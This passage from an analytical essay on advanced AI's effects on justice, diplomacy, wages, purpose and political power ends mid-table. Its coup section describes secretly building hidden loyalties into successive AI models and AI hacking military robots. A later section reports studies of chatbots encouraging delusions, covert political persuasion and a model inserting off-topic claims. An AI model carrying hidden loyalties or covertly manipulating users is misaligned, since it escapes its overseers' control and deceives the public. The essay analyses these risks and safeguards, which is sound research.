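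Amodei wants AI to assist judges, not replace them. Laws rely on vague standards such as "cruel and unusual punishment", which two judges may apply differently. An AI can apply such a standard the same way every time, and researchers can test it for bias more thoroughly than they could test a person. But a consistent system can still be unfair, and its bias could affect every case in the country rather than only those in one courtroom. A superintelligence could apply a chosen standard better, but someone would still have to decide what counts as cruel, and people disagree about that because they have different values.

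### Whether AI could help people make peace

Amodei also suggests that AI could collect citizens' opinions, find common ground and look for compromises. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect tools for coordination and cooperation on an unprecedented scale. Such tools could help where people misunderstand each other. If residents oppose a housing plan because they fear traffic, an AI might find a version with a bus route that satisfies both them and the people who need homes. But a landlord who profits from the housing shortage may understand the plan perfectly and oppose it because it would ease the shortage.

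The same distinction applies to war. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that, because war is costly, there is usually a settlement that both sides should prefer to fighting. Suppose two countries both want a province worth $100 billion, a war would cost each of them $10 billion, and the first country has a 60% chance of winning. If they fight, the first country gains an average of $50 billion after the cost of the war, and the second gains $30 billion. Any division that gives the first country between $50 billion and $70 billion is better for both than war.

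If the first country puts its chance of winning at 80% and the second puts it at 50%, they can't agree, because the first will accept no less than $70 billion and the second will give up no more than $60 billion. A mediator they both trusted could make a deal possible again by persuading them that the true figure is 60%. This is the strongest argument for AI in diplomacy, and a superintelligence might estimate the odds far better than any general. But each country has a reason to exaggerate its strength and hide its weapons, so the mediator would have to work from misleading information.

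Even perfect information might not prevent war. If the first country is growing stronger and will have a 90% chance of winning in a few years, it could then demand at least $80 billion. The second would get at most $20 billion, less than the $30 billion it can expect from fighting now. The second may therefore attack at once, unless the first can convincingly promise not to use its future strength. A superintelligence might make some promises easier to trust by inventing better ways to monitor weapons without exposing military secrets, but someone would still have to punish a country that broke its word.

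The countries also have no correct way to divide the $20 billion between the lowest and highest acceptable shares, because whatever one gains the other loses. The calculation also assumes that the people who choose war suffer its losses. A ruler who would lose power in peacetime may prefer a war that ruins the country, and a mediator cannot change that preference by explaining the damage.

A superintelligence might instead be persuasive enough to talk leaders into peace. Nobody has shown that this is possible, and such an AI could presumably also talk a government into war. Each side would also want its own AI to negotiate, or at least to check the mediator's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn against leaving all such problems to a future superintelligence, because some will arise before it exists. For example, governments would have to agree on who controls an AI mediator before they could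 use it.

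## Work, income and purpose

Most people live on what they earn from work, so they could miss out on the gains of a much richer economy if machines did that work. Similar fears about earlier machines proved wrong in the long run. Smith (2026), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, points out that the median American earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation, despite decades of automation. Machines took over particular tasks and people moved to others. Many of these were new, including digital media marketing and dance therapy, which were not jobs in 1950.

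Superintelligence might break this pattern, for the following reasons:

1. People who lost work to machines have so far found other tasks that machines couldn't do.
2. An ASI, with robots for the physical part, could do virtually all tasks, including any new ones.
3. So displaced workers would have almost nowhere to go where a machine couldn't compete with them.
4. Employers would then pay a person no more than it costs to have a machine do the same work.

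In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) give a reason to accept premise 2. They divide jobs into very small mental operations and argue that a new job only recombines existing operations. Writing instructions for a chatbot became a job a few years ago, but it consists of deciding what one wants, drafting a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. A machine that had mastered all of these operations could do the new job as soon as it existed.

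The conclusion is about pay. People could still find work in such an economy, but it might pay very little.

### Wages that rise and then fall

In Korinek and Suh's model, as in Jones and Tonetti's, the economy needs many tasks that can't fully replace one another. Machines can do a share $\Phi$ of the tasks, and only people can do the rest. With one unit of labour, $K$ units of machines and an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, output $Y$ and the wage $w$ are

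$$Y = \frac{1}{\Phi^2/K + (1-\Phi)^2}, \qquad w = (1-\Phi)^2\,Y^2$$

With four units of machines, the formulas give:

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 20% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 98% |
| 40% | 2.5 | 2.25 | 90% |
| 60% | 4 | 2.56 | 64% |
| 70% | 4.7 | 2 | 42% |
| 80% or more | 5 | 1 | 20% |

Wages rise at first because machines free people to concentrate on the tasks that only people can do. Once about 55% of tasks are automated, wages start to fall because workers are crowded into the remaining tasks and each extra worker adds less. At 80%, workers and machines are spread equally densely across their tasks, so a worker's labor is worth exactly as much as a machine's. Output never falls during this process, so a booming economy doesn't guarantee good wages.

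The table keeps the number of machines fixed, but high profits would lead investors to build more, which would make workers scarce again and push wages up. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. If some tasks always remain for people, the values in their simulations imply that wages keep growing as long as the share of those tasks shrinks by less than 18% a year. Moderately fast automation is better for workers than slow or very fast automation, because wages grow by 18% a year if the share shrinks by 9%, but by only 2% if it shrinks by 1% and 6% if it shrinks by 15%.

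If machines eventually take over every task, wages collapse no matter how much is invested. In a simulation where this takes 20 years, wages grow slightly, then collapse before the end. If it takes five years, they collapse after about three. In a third scenario, AI quickly automates a large part of the economy but leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages also collapse in this scenario, but they start to recover around year nine, once there are enough machines to make workers scarce again.

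Korinek and Suh's results depend on what else is scarce. When they add a fixed resource, such as minerals, that accounts for a tenth of output, wages peak after about 10 years even with slow automation, and after 25 years workers are worth no more than machines. Faster technological progress counteracts this by raising the return to everything, including labour.

The main version of the model treats everyone as a single household that owns all the machines, so the household's income is highest when its wage has collapsed. This simplification matters more than the exact numbers, because real people own very unequal amounts of capital and many own almost none.

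### The price of replacing a worker

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, studies the point at which computing systems can do all valuable work, controlling robots where necessary. Wages don't fall to zero, because computing power is still scarce. Someone who does a job frees the chips that would otherwise do it, and the wage settles at the value of those chips:

$$w = p \times c$$

Here $p$ is the price of a unit of computing power and $c$ is the number of units needed to match the worker at the most demanding task he or she can do.

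Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between $10^{16}$ and $10^{18}$ operations a second. Suppose matching a worker takes $10^{16}$, and a chip capable of $10^{15}$ rents for $2 an hour. Ten chips could then replace the worker for $20 an hour, so no employer would pay the worker more than that. At $10^{18}$, the replacement would need 1,000 chips, and the wage limit would be $2,000 an hour. But a machine doesn't have to imitate a whole brain to do a job. If better software needed only $10^{13}$ operations a second, one chip could replace a hundred workers, and the limit would be two cents an hour.

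Labour's share of income shrinks whatever the wage is, because the number of chips can keep growing while the number of people can't. Four billion workers at $10^{16}$ operations each have a combined capacity of $4 \times 10^{25}$, and Restrepo puts the computing capacity of today's economy at about $10^{21}$. If computing capacity doubled every year, it would match the workers' capacity after about 15 years, and labour could then receive at most half of all income. That limit would fall to 1% in less than seven more years.

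Labour's share of income could fall to 1% without making workers poorer as a group. This would happen if total wages stayed at $50 trillion while the world economy grew to $5,000 trillion. Restrepo argues that the AI economy would have to pay workers at least as much in total as they earned before, because they could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) find this much less certain in *Discussion*, their reply to Restrepo. His argument compares full automation with no automation at all, but today's workers already benefit from partial automation. In the table above, the wage in the last row equals the wage in the first, as Restrepo's argument allows, but it is less than 40% of the peak wage. The zone without AI would also need land and energy, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo concedes that his argument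 fails in that case, though he expects AI to make such resources more plentiful.

How wages reach this level depends on what limits automation. If chips are scarce, Restrepo expects workers to move gradually from one task to the next. If the limit is software, each breakthrough can automate a task suddenly. In that case, workers with the last skill that machines lack would earn a large premium, then lose all of it at once when that skill is automated.

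There are two reasons to expect a slow transition. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis which found that, in many jobs computer vision could already do, people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that physical work takes far more computing power than desk work. Under this assumption, labour keeps a substantial share of income for a long time, though that share falls to zero by year 100 in the paper's example.

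Some work may stay with people because customers want a person to do it. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose struggle is part of what spectators pay for. Restrepo doubts that this extends very far, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. His doubt seems right for medicine, where people mostly want the result, but less convincing for a football match or a funeral. The effect on wages depends on how many people such jobs could employ.

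### The reply from comparative advantage

Smith accepts that AI may become better than people at everything, but he still thinks people could have plentiful, well-paid jobs. He relies on comparative advantage, the principle that everyone should do what they are least bad at relative to their other options. Suppose a unit of computing power can produce $1,000 of value an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. Using the chips for medicine would sacrifice $2,000 to gain $1,000, so the chips should do engineering and the human should see the patient, even though the human produces only a fifth as much value as the chips would in that job.

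The example works because there aren't enough chips for both jobs. If anyone could add another unit of computing power for $100, it would be profitable to use one for medicine as well. The human doctor provides a fifth as much value per hour as that unit would, so patients would pay at most $20 for an appointment. She would still have a comparative advantage in medicine, but she wouldn't earn enough to live on.

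Smith replies that however cheap chips become, a richer society will find more valuable uses for them, so AI will always have something better to do. Restrepo's model suggests otherwise. If AI did only engineering, the supply of engineering would keep growing while the supply of medicine stayed fixed, until another hour of medicine was worth more than another hour of engineering. AI would then do both, and the cost of computing would set the price of both. Smith's argument is sound while chips are the scarce input, which could be a long time because chip factories are so expensive. It is much less convincing as a claim about all future levels of abundance.

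The argument also fails if AI and people compete for the same resources, as Smith himself stresses. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after the car arrived, but the land and human attention they needed became more valuable for other uses. If data centres bid up the price of energy and land far enough, people might be unable to afford food. Smith therefore favours some limit on the resources data centres may use.

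Matthew Barnett quantifies this danger in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. Suppose output is $A L^a K^b$, where $A$ is technology, $L$ is labour (people and AI together) and $K$ is capital. Because land is fixed, $a + b$ is less than 1. If $a$ is 0.6 and $b$ is 0.3, increasing labour and capital tenfold multiplies the wage by $10^{-0.1}$, a fall of about 21%. Better technology can offset this, but Barnett expects progress to eventually hit physical limits while the number of AI workers keeps growing. In 2025 he guessed that wages had a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100. He adds that people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity.

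### Jobs and labour's share in 2026

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, an American payroll company. The paper follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, and ranks occupations by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could help with or do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. This left young workers' employment in the exposed occupations down 19% relative to the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81), compared with 15% a year earlier.

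Experienced workers showed no such gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6%. Firms mostly hired fewer young people, and didn't dismiss more of them or cut base pay. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks, while employment was flat or rising in those where people use it to assist their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. Some of the trends began before ChatGPT, the gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is smaller in national surveys. Their sample also over-represents large firms and includes only those that survived. But the gap remains when they exclude technology companies or allow for remote work and rising interest rates, and it kept widening long after rates had peaked.

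French data look similar. In *Generative AI*, published by the Banque de France in October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29. Fewer contracts ended as well, and firms that used AI intensively had about as many employees as other firms. So a slump in hiring need not mean fewer jobs overall, though it can still make a first job harder to find.

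Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, a decline that is hard to attribute to AI. A generally weak job market for beginners could explain part of the decline in other countries too, but it would not explain a gap in hiring between exposed and unexposed jobs.

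Labour's share of American income is at a record low. Employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to the International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026), and 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. But the decline began long before today's AI. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports, using a broader measure, that the share fell from 67.8% to 58.4% between 1987 and 2019. Pay can also rise while labour's share falls. If the share drops from 60% to 50% while output per worker rises by 30%, the average worker earns about 8% more.

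This evidence does not directly test the claim about superintelligence, which concerns machines that leave people no better task to move to. The AI of 2026 still leaves many such tasks. Ordinary automation would also be expected to reduce hiring of beginners. Good news about wages is equally inconclusive, because wages in Korinek and Suh's model rise until machines can do more than half of all tasks. Stronger evidence would be a fall in experienced workers' pay while output grew quickly, or AI taking over new occupations before many people had entered them.

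### What mathematicians do next

Mathematics and theoretical computer science are the clearest examples so far of fields where AI has overtaken professionals at their most prestigious task. Since the AI proofs of 2026, researchers in these fields have had to decide what their own work is for.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may use AI. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, while the two previous editions drew about 800.

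Hiring raises the same problem. Fortnow reports in *How Will We Judge?* (2026) that a group of theory faculty has urged committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. Answers to live questions are harder to fake than a video, whose script an AI could write. But the proposal may favour people who built a record before July 2026, so beginners could again lose the most.

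These rules reflect one side of an old disagreement about what mathematicians produce. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Bessis, a former research mathematician, agrees and cites his own career. He became known for solving a classical problem, but he thinks his best work was two definitions in a paper he never submitted to a journal. Once he had those definitions, the theorems followed fairly easily. Yet the profession gives its best jobs to those who prove the hardest theorems, and G. H. Hardy dismissed explaining mathematics as work for "second-rate minds".

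Bessis's subtitle suggests that AI could destroy mathematics and barely touch it. Both are possible because the effect depends on what mathematicians are meant to produce. AI has already taken over much of the profession if the product is theorems, but if it is understanding, most of the work is still undone after a proof that nobody can read, such as the 250,000-page version of the Riemann proof.

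Thurston's view describes the value of mathematics better, but it gives less reason than it seems to expect mathematicians to keep their jobs. Engineers who rely on a theorem need only know that it is true. An AI might also become better than any professor at finding the right definitions and explaining them. People would still have to understand the mathematics themselves, just as they have to do their own exercise, but they would not necessarily be paid for it.

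### Purpose without needed work

In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes warned that an end to scarcity would leave mankind "deprived of its traditional purpose", as O'Neill and colleagues recall. Losing some jobs would do little harm to people's sense of purpose. O'Neill and colleagues cite studies, based on data from 2013, in which the easiest jobs to automate tended to be less satisfying, partly because they were repetitive. An ASI could also automate more satisfying jobs.

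Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers the extreme case in which technology has solved every practical problem and society uses it well. He distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. In the shallow kind, people no longer need to earn money and can fill their days with hobbies, learning and family. In the deep kind, these activities lose their practical point too, because a drug could keep people as fit as jogging does and a machine could put knowledge straight into their brains.

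Bostrom still thinks life could be very good. People could have more pleasure and richer experiences, and could do things for their own sake. They could also adopt artificial purposes. A golfer, for example, wants to get the ball into the hole with a club and within the rules, so a robot that carried it there would be no help. Other purposes depend on who carries them out, such as keeping a promise to a friend or continuing a family tradition.

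Restrepo is more pessimistic, though he was not replying to Bostrom. Work has given people recognition as well as income, because others depended on it. If half of all workers stopped today, the economy would collapse, but he writes, "In the AGI world, we would not be missed." Golf doesn't provide the same recognition, because nobody else depends on how well someone plays. Thompson and colleagues write that as people's basic needs are met, they may look for creativity and learning in their work, and full automation would remove those opportunities unless AI offered a substitute.

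Bostrom's social purposes answer part of this objection, since a child would miss a parent, and a choir would miss its only bass, however capable the machines were. But these purposes don't replace a nurse's knowledge that strangers need her. Many retired people live well without that knowledge, but most of them can look back on a working life. Nobody knows how a whole society would fare if strangers had never needed anyone's work.

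### Ways of sharing the income

If wages become a small part of income, most people will need another source. Restrepo suggests a universal income paid for by the owners of computing power, and O'Neill and colleagues propose combining one with a wealth tax. American output is now roughly $90,000 per person a year, so a payment of one-fifth would be about $18,000, or $180,000 if output grew tenfold. The usual objection is that people would stop working, which matters less once the economy no longer depends on their work but still applies during the transition. A more serious problem is that a later government could cut the payment, and the people who depended on it could no longer put pressure on that government by refusing to work. National schemes also wouldn't help countries that own few chips and can't tax the owners elsewhere.

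Under **public ownership**, people would receive a return as owners. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and distributing what it earns. This gives citizens a stronger claim than a benefit does, but gives whoever manages the resource great power. A fund could also easily own the wrong assets. Korinek and Suh expect computing power to earn very high returns at first but eventually no more than other capital, while fixed resources such as land or minerals may become the real source of scarcity. A fund that bought only chips at the height of the boom might have little to distribute later.

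**Taxes on AI** could both raise money and protect wages. In the earlier example, a 50% tax on renting chips would raise the cost of replacing a worker, and therefore the limit on the worker's wage, from $20 to $30 an hour. Customers would pay higher prices, and companies could move their data centres to a country without the tax. Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation can bring workers large gains, but society gives up a growing part of its output. When that output includes medicines, people's health may suffer too.

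Governments could also reserve some jobs for people, such as judge and priest. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even after machines can do everything. The policy makes sense where people value having a human in the role. Elsewhere it would force patients or customers to accept worse service to preserve someone else's job, and paying that person directly would be cheaper.

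## Concentrated power and the gradual loss of human influence

People whose work nobody needs lose bargaining power as well as income. A strike hurts because the employer depends on the strikers, and a ruler falls when soldiers and officials stop obeying. If machines did all these jobs, people could lose their freedom even if every AI system did exactly what its operators wanted. An AI takeover, in which the systems gain control against human wishes, is a separate danger.

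### Taking power without soldiers or officials

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, take over a country, including an established democracy. The reasoning is roughly:

1. Today even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate.
2. AI that surpasses top experts, together with robots, could replace these people.
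3. A leader could get such AI to obey him or her alone.
4. So that leader could seize power, and keep it, without anyone else's support.

A small group of soldiers can carry out a coup if other forces don't intervene. Ten did so in Ghana in 1981, and 60 deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967. Mature democracies rarely have coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too. Someone who controlled part of an automated army wouldn't have to win over any soldiers, only keep the other units from intervening.

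The plotters would also have a large AI workforce. Davidson and colleagues start from an Epoch AI estimate that the largest AI company of 2030 will have about $10^{23}$ operations a second. They put the human brain at $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$, so the company could run between one million and ten billion copies of an AI as efficient as a brain. The higher brain estimates that Restrepo cites would cut this to between 100,000 and ten million. Even 100,000 AI experts, working around the clock and never leaking to journalists, would give the plotters more help than any past conspiracy has had.

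A leader could demand the AI's obedience openly. The head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so insisting that military robots follow his orders would sound reasonable. If the designers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state but never settle which takes priority, the robots may carry out an illegal order. During a war or the threat of one, fewer people would have time to notice the flaw.

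The loyalty could also be secret. Once AI does most of the research at an AI company, the chief executive could have it build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would pass it on to their successors, until models with that loyalty controlled weapons. Today this would take a lot of technical work by people who might report it.

If a few executives or officials keep the best AI to themselves, they may not need loyal machines to seize power. They could use the AI to hack the army's robots, or to build their own force without hiring anyone. Governments also have many powers they rarely use because they lack the staff. Cheap AI labour might let an elected leader use these powers without breaking the law, for example by investigating every opponent's taxes and leaving supporters alone.

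Competition makes it harder for anyone to monopolise the best AI. Anthropic and OpenAI released their proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day, so neither can have been far ahead on that kind of problem. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that more than twenty groups have trained models with near-record budgets since 2020, compared with four in the two decades before, but they expect the number of such groups to shrink as costs rise. They also cite an estimated 40% chance that the first four months of fully automated AI research would bring three years' worth of progress from software alone, which would turn a four-month lead into a three-year one. Such a speed-up depends on whether automated researchers can make up for scarce chips, which Whitfill and Wu could not settle with their data.

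Competition between companies does little to restrain a head of state who lawfully commands the robots, since he could buy them from several rivals. Courts and elections may not stop him either. A ruling or election result against him has force only if it is carried out, and in an automated government that job might fall to machines that obey him.

Much therefore depends on rules about whom AI obeys. Davidson and colleagues want AI to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty. They also want armed forces to use AI from several independent developers and to make sure no one person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. Auditors with access to each model's training data would search the model for hidden aims. In an experiment by Marks and colleagues, teams with that access found an objective that researchers had planted in a model, while a team that could only question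 the model did not.

A rule that robots must refuse illegal orders would require them to judge what is illegal, perhaps during a constitutional crisis, and few generals would welcome that. Splitting command among several officials seems the better safeguard because it depends less on the robots' judgement. A determined leader might still remove that safeguard. But Davidson and colleagues think many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity came along, so safeguards that exist before the robots are deployed might prevent most attempts.

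### When institutions no longer need people

People could also lose influence without anyone plotting to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people's labour and thinking. If AI removes that need, only deliberate steering keeps the systems serving people. That steering also weakens, because customers without wages and citizens who pay no taxes are easier to ignore. Companies and governments that keep people in charge fall behind competitors that don't. Society as a whole could drift away from what people want even if every AI system followed its instructions.

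**The economy.** Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and most consumers depend on their earnings to spend. If output grew tenfold while consumer spending only doubled, its share would fall to 14%. People would buy twice as much, but most companies would serve other customers, such as the builders of data centres. Kulveit and colleagues call this "relative disempowerment". It would become absolute if people could no longer afford necessities, which Smith also fears.

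A good objection to the idea of an economy that serves nobody is that machines own nothing unless the law allows it, so the profits would still belong to people. But the owners might be very few, and they might not keep control either. Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite a strong starting position.

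**Culture.** An ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them, which limits how harmful it can become. AI could keep such an ideology alive and refine it without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues describe "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023, as an early, mild example of a cultural pattern that machines help to spread. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and even some models from other companies would adopt the character after a few lines of prompting. This is the most speculative part of the argument, because companies can now usually train their chatbots out of the character, which makes it very different from a self-sustaining ideology.

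Governments depend on citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite Charles Tilly's argument that this dependence helped make states more responsive to their citizens. A state that funded itself by taxing AI companies and used machines for policing would have less reason to educate people or listen to them.

Some writers call this the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to be poorer and worse governed than others. But resource income doesn't determine the outcome. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which were both very poor in the 1970s and later had similar resource income per person. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog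 argue that rulers share the money when they fear losing power. Norway was a stable democracy with capable officials before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per person.

Many rich democracies resemble Norway in this respect, which is somewhat reassuring. However, an automated army would give rulers less reason to fear an uprising, and Norway's voters have always relied on human officials to carry out their decisions. Unlike an oil state, a state funded by AI might also not need any people to run it, or have to plan for the day its income runs out.

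Repairing one of these systems can weaken another. If the state supports people whose wages have collapsed, they come to rely on a government that no longer needs their taxes. If it restricts manipulative AI content, it gains power over what citizens hear. If citizens respond by deciding more questions directly, whoever shapes the culture gains power over the state. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Their reasoning shows that no single repair is enough, but it doesn't show that several repairs together would fail. Courts, elections and a free press already protect one another, and countries could add a constitutional right to an income while their governments still need citizens.

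Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse. People act on the changes they expect from a technology before those changes are complete, just as depositors withdraw their money when they hear a rumour that their bank is going bankrupt. Local opposition has already stopped American data centre projects, long before AI could make anyone's consent unnecessary.

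This is a strong objection to the idea that people would lose power smoothly, but a weaker one to the claim that resistance gets harder with time, since opponents have the most leverage while their work and taxes still matter. A country that restrains AI may also lose ground to one that doesn't. Jedlička himself thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could itself cause major social conflict.

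AI could also make citizens stronger. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would represent a person's interests in negotiations too fast or complicated for people to follow. *AI Risk and the Resource Curse*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, proposes making AI available to everyone as the remedy for concentrated power. O'Neill and colleagues would treat AI as a commons and favour systems that work as tools over those that act on their own. Open access would help a tenant contest an eviction or a journalist search a government's accounts. But even if a model is free, the chips needed to run it are not, so a citizen who runs one copy is still badly outmatched by a ministry that runs a million. Open models are also available to attackers.

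### Change faster than institutions can follow

All these remedies take time to agree on. To show the effect of having much less time, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the ten years after 1925. In their scenario, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later.

The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 illustrates how speed can affect a single decision. President Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles on 16 October and announced a naval blockade six and a half days later. Many of his advisers had at first favoured an air strike, which could have killed Soviet soldiers and started a wider war. If events had moved ten times as fast, he would have had about 15 hours to decide, and the whole crisis would have lasted 31 hours. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a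 decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

The danger comes from technology speeding up while people don't. If people sped up equally, the same events would just happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to living through a century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Official schedules are also slow to change. For example, the FDA must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, which may have delayed the first COVID-19 vaccine in the United States. If change came ten times faster, those 15 days would contain as much of it as five months do at today's pace.

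AI already changes faster than most laws. It is not unusual for a major law to take two years, and at the recent pace, the length of the tasks AI can complete would grow about a hundredfold in that time.

The thought experiment probably exaggerates how quickly anything that needs factories or wide adoption would arrive. The Manhattan Project, for example, spent most of its money on industrial plants, which no amount of intelligence would have built in three months. Software and cyberattacks, however, could come very fast. Institutions can also hurry, as many did in the first months of the pandemic. AI advisers could help them move faster still, though MacAskill and Moorhouse expect human brains and institutional schedules to remain the bottleneck. Officials could avoid that bottleneck by letting AI decide, but this would give up the human influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear losing.

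In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called it "deeply unclear" whether society is mature enough for the power AI will bring. He still recommended limited rules until there is evidence for stronger ones, because regulation often backfires. That is sensible if the evidence builds up slowly, but if AI develops as fast as he thinks possible, legislators may have to draft the stronger rules in advance and specify what evidence would bring them into force.

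### Persuasion and dependence on AI advice

Voters can correct a government's mistakes only if they can still form their own opinions, and AI is now very good at changing people's opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, top performers from a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions, and found it more persuasive than the experts on social and political issues. This weighs against Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about AI persuasion, though it doesn't test their narrower prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests.

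The most capable model isn't necessarily the most persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 participants. Additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Both had a larger effect than using a larger model or giving it personal information about the listener. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

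Conversations with AI can also change what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults in which AI asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. After conversations of about seven minutes, signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did, so a campaign could gain a lot from AI without changing anyone's opinion.

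Participants in these experiments were paid for their attention. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a general-purpose chatbot, which 3,160 Americans used for everyday tasks over eight weeks. Some had a version that quietly argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Others had a normal version, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

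| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

Hidden persuasion did little partly because the subject rarely came up. Even after Velez and colleagues added features to encourage talk about the economy, 40% of the targeted users never saw it mentioned. Being in the targeted group raised the chance of hearing the intended argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those who heard it was about 0.034/0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations. That is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so a passing remark is evidently much weaker than a sustained argument.

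Users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Losing their trust may also weaken the message, since *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that a chatbot persuades less when people think it is politically biased. A company that manipulated its users would risk losing them to competitors, and outsiders could catch it by asking the same questions before and after each update. People noticed quickly in May 2025 when the chatbot Grok started raising a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball.

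These results make secret mass persuasion by chatbot look much less threatening than the earlier experiments did, but they don't rule it out. A one-point shift would reverse an election that stood at 50.5% to 49.5%, though the estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could be zero. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, so a company that trained a model to persuade might produce a larger effect. Persuasion by AI can also help people think more clearly. Across nine trials, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations.

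People might also give up their judgement voluntarily. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. In some, Claude encouraged delusions of persecution. In others, it wrote complete personal messages that users appeared to send word for word. Conversations with these signs became more common over time, and users rated them higher than other conversations.

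Competition could make this problem worse, because companies attract more users by giving them what they rate highly. Audits for political bias would not catch it, since the advice may have no political slant. But the study measured the potential for harm, and asking for help with a difficult letter is often sensible. It would be more worrying if people who had relied on AI for years made worse decisions without it, or if millions of them made the same mistake at once.

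### How capable the AI would have to be

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, examines an unlikely but severe outcome in which human-level AGI, not superintelligence, concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. The other scenarios don't strictly require an ASI either, though some need much more capable systems than others:

| Scenario | AI it would need | Signs that it had begun |
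|---|---|---|
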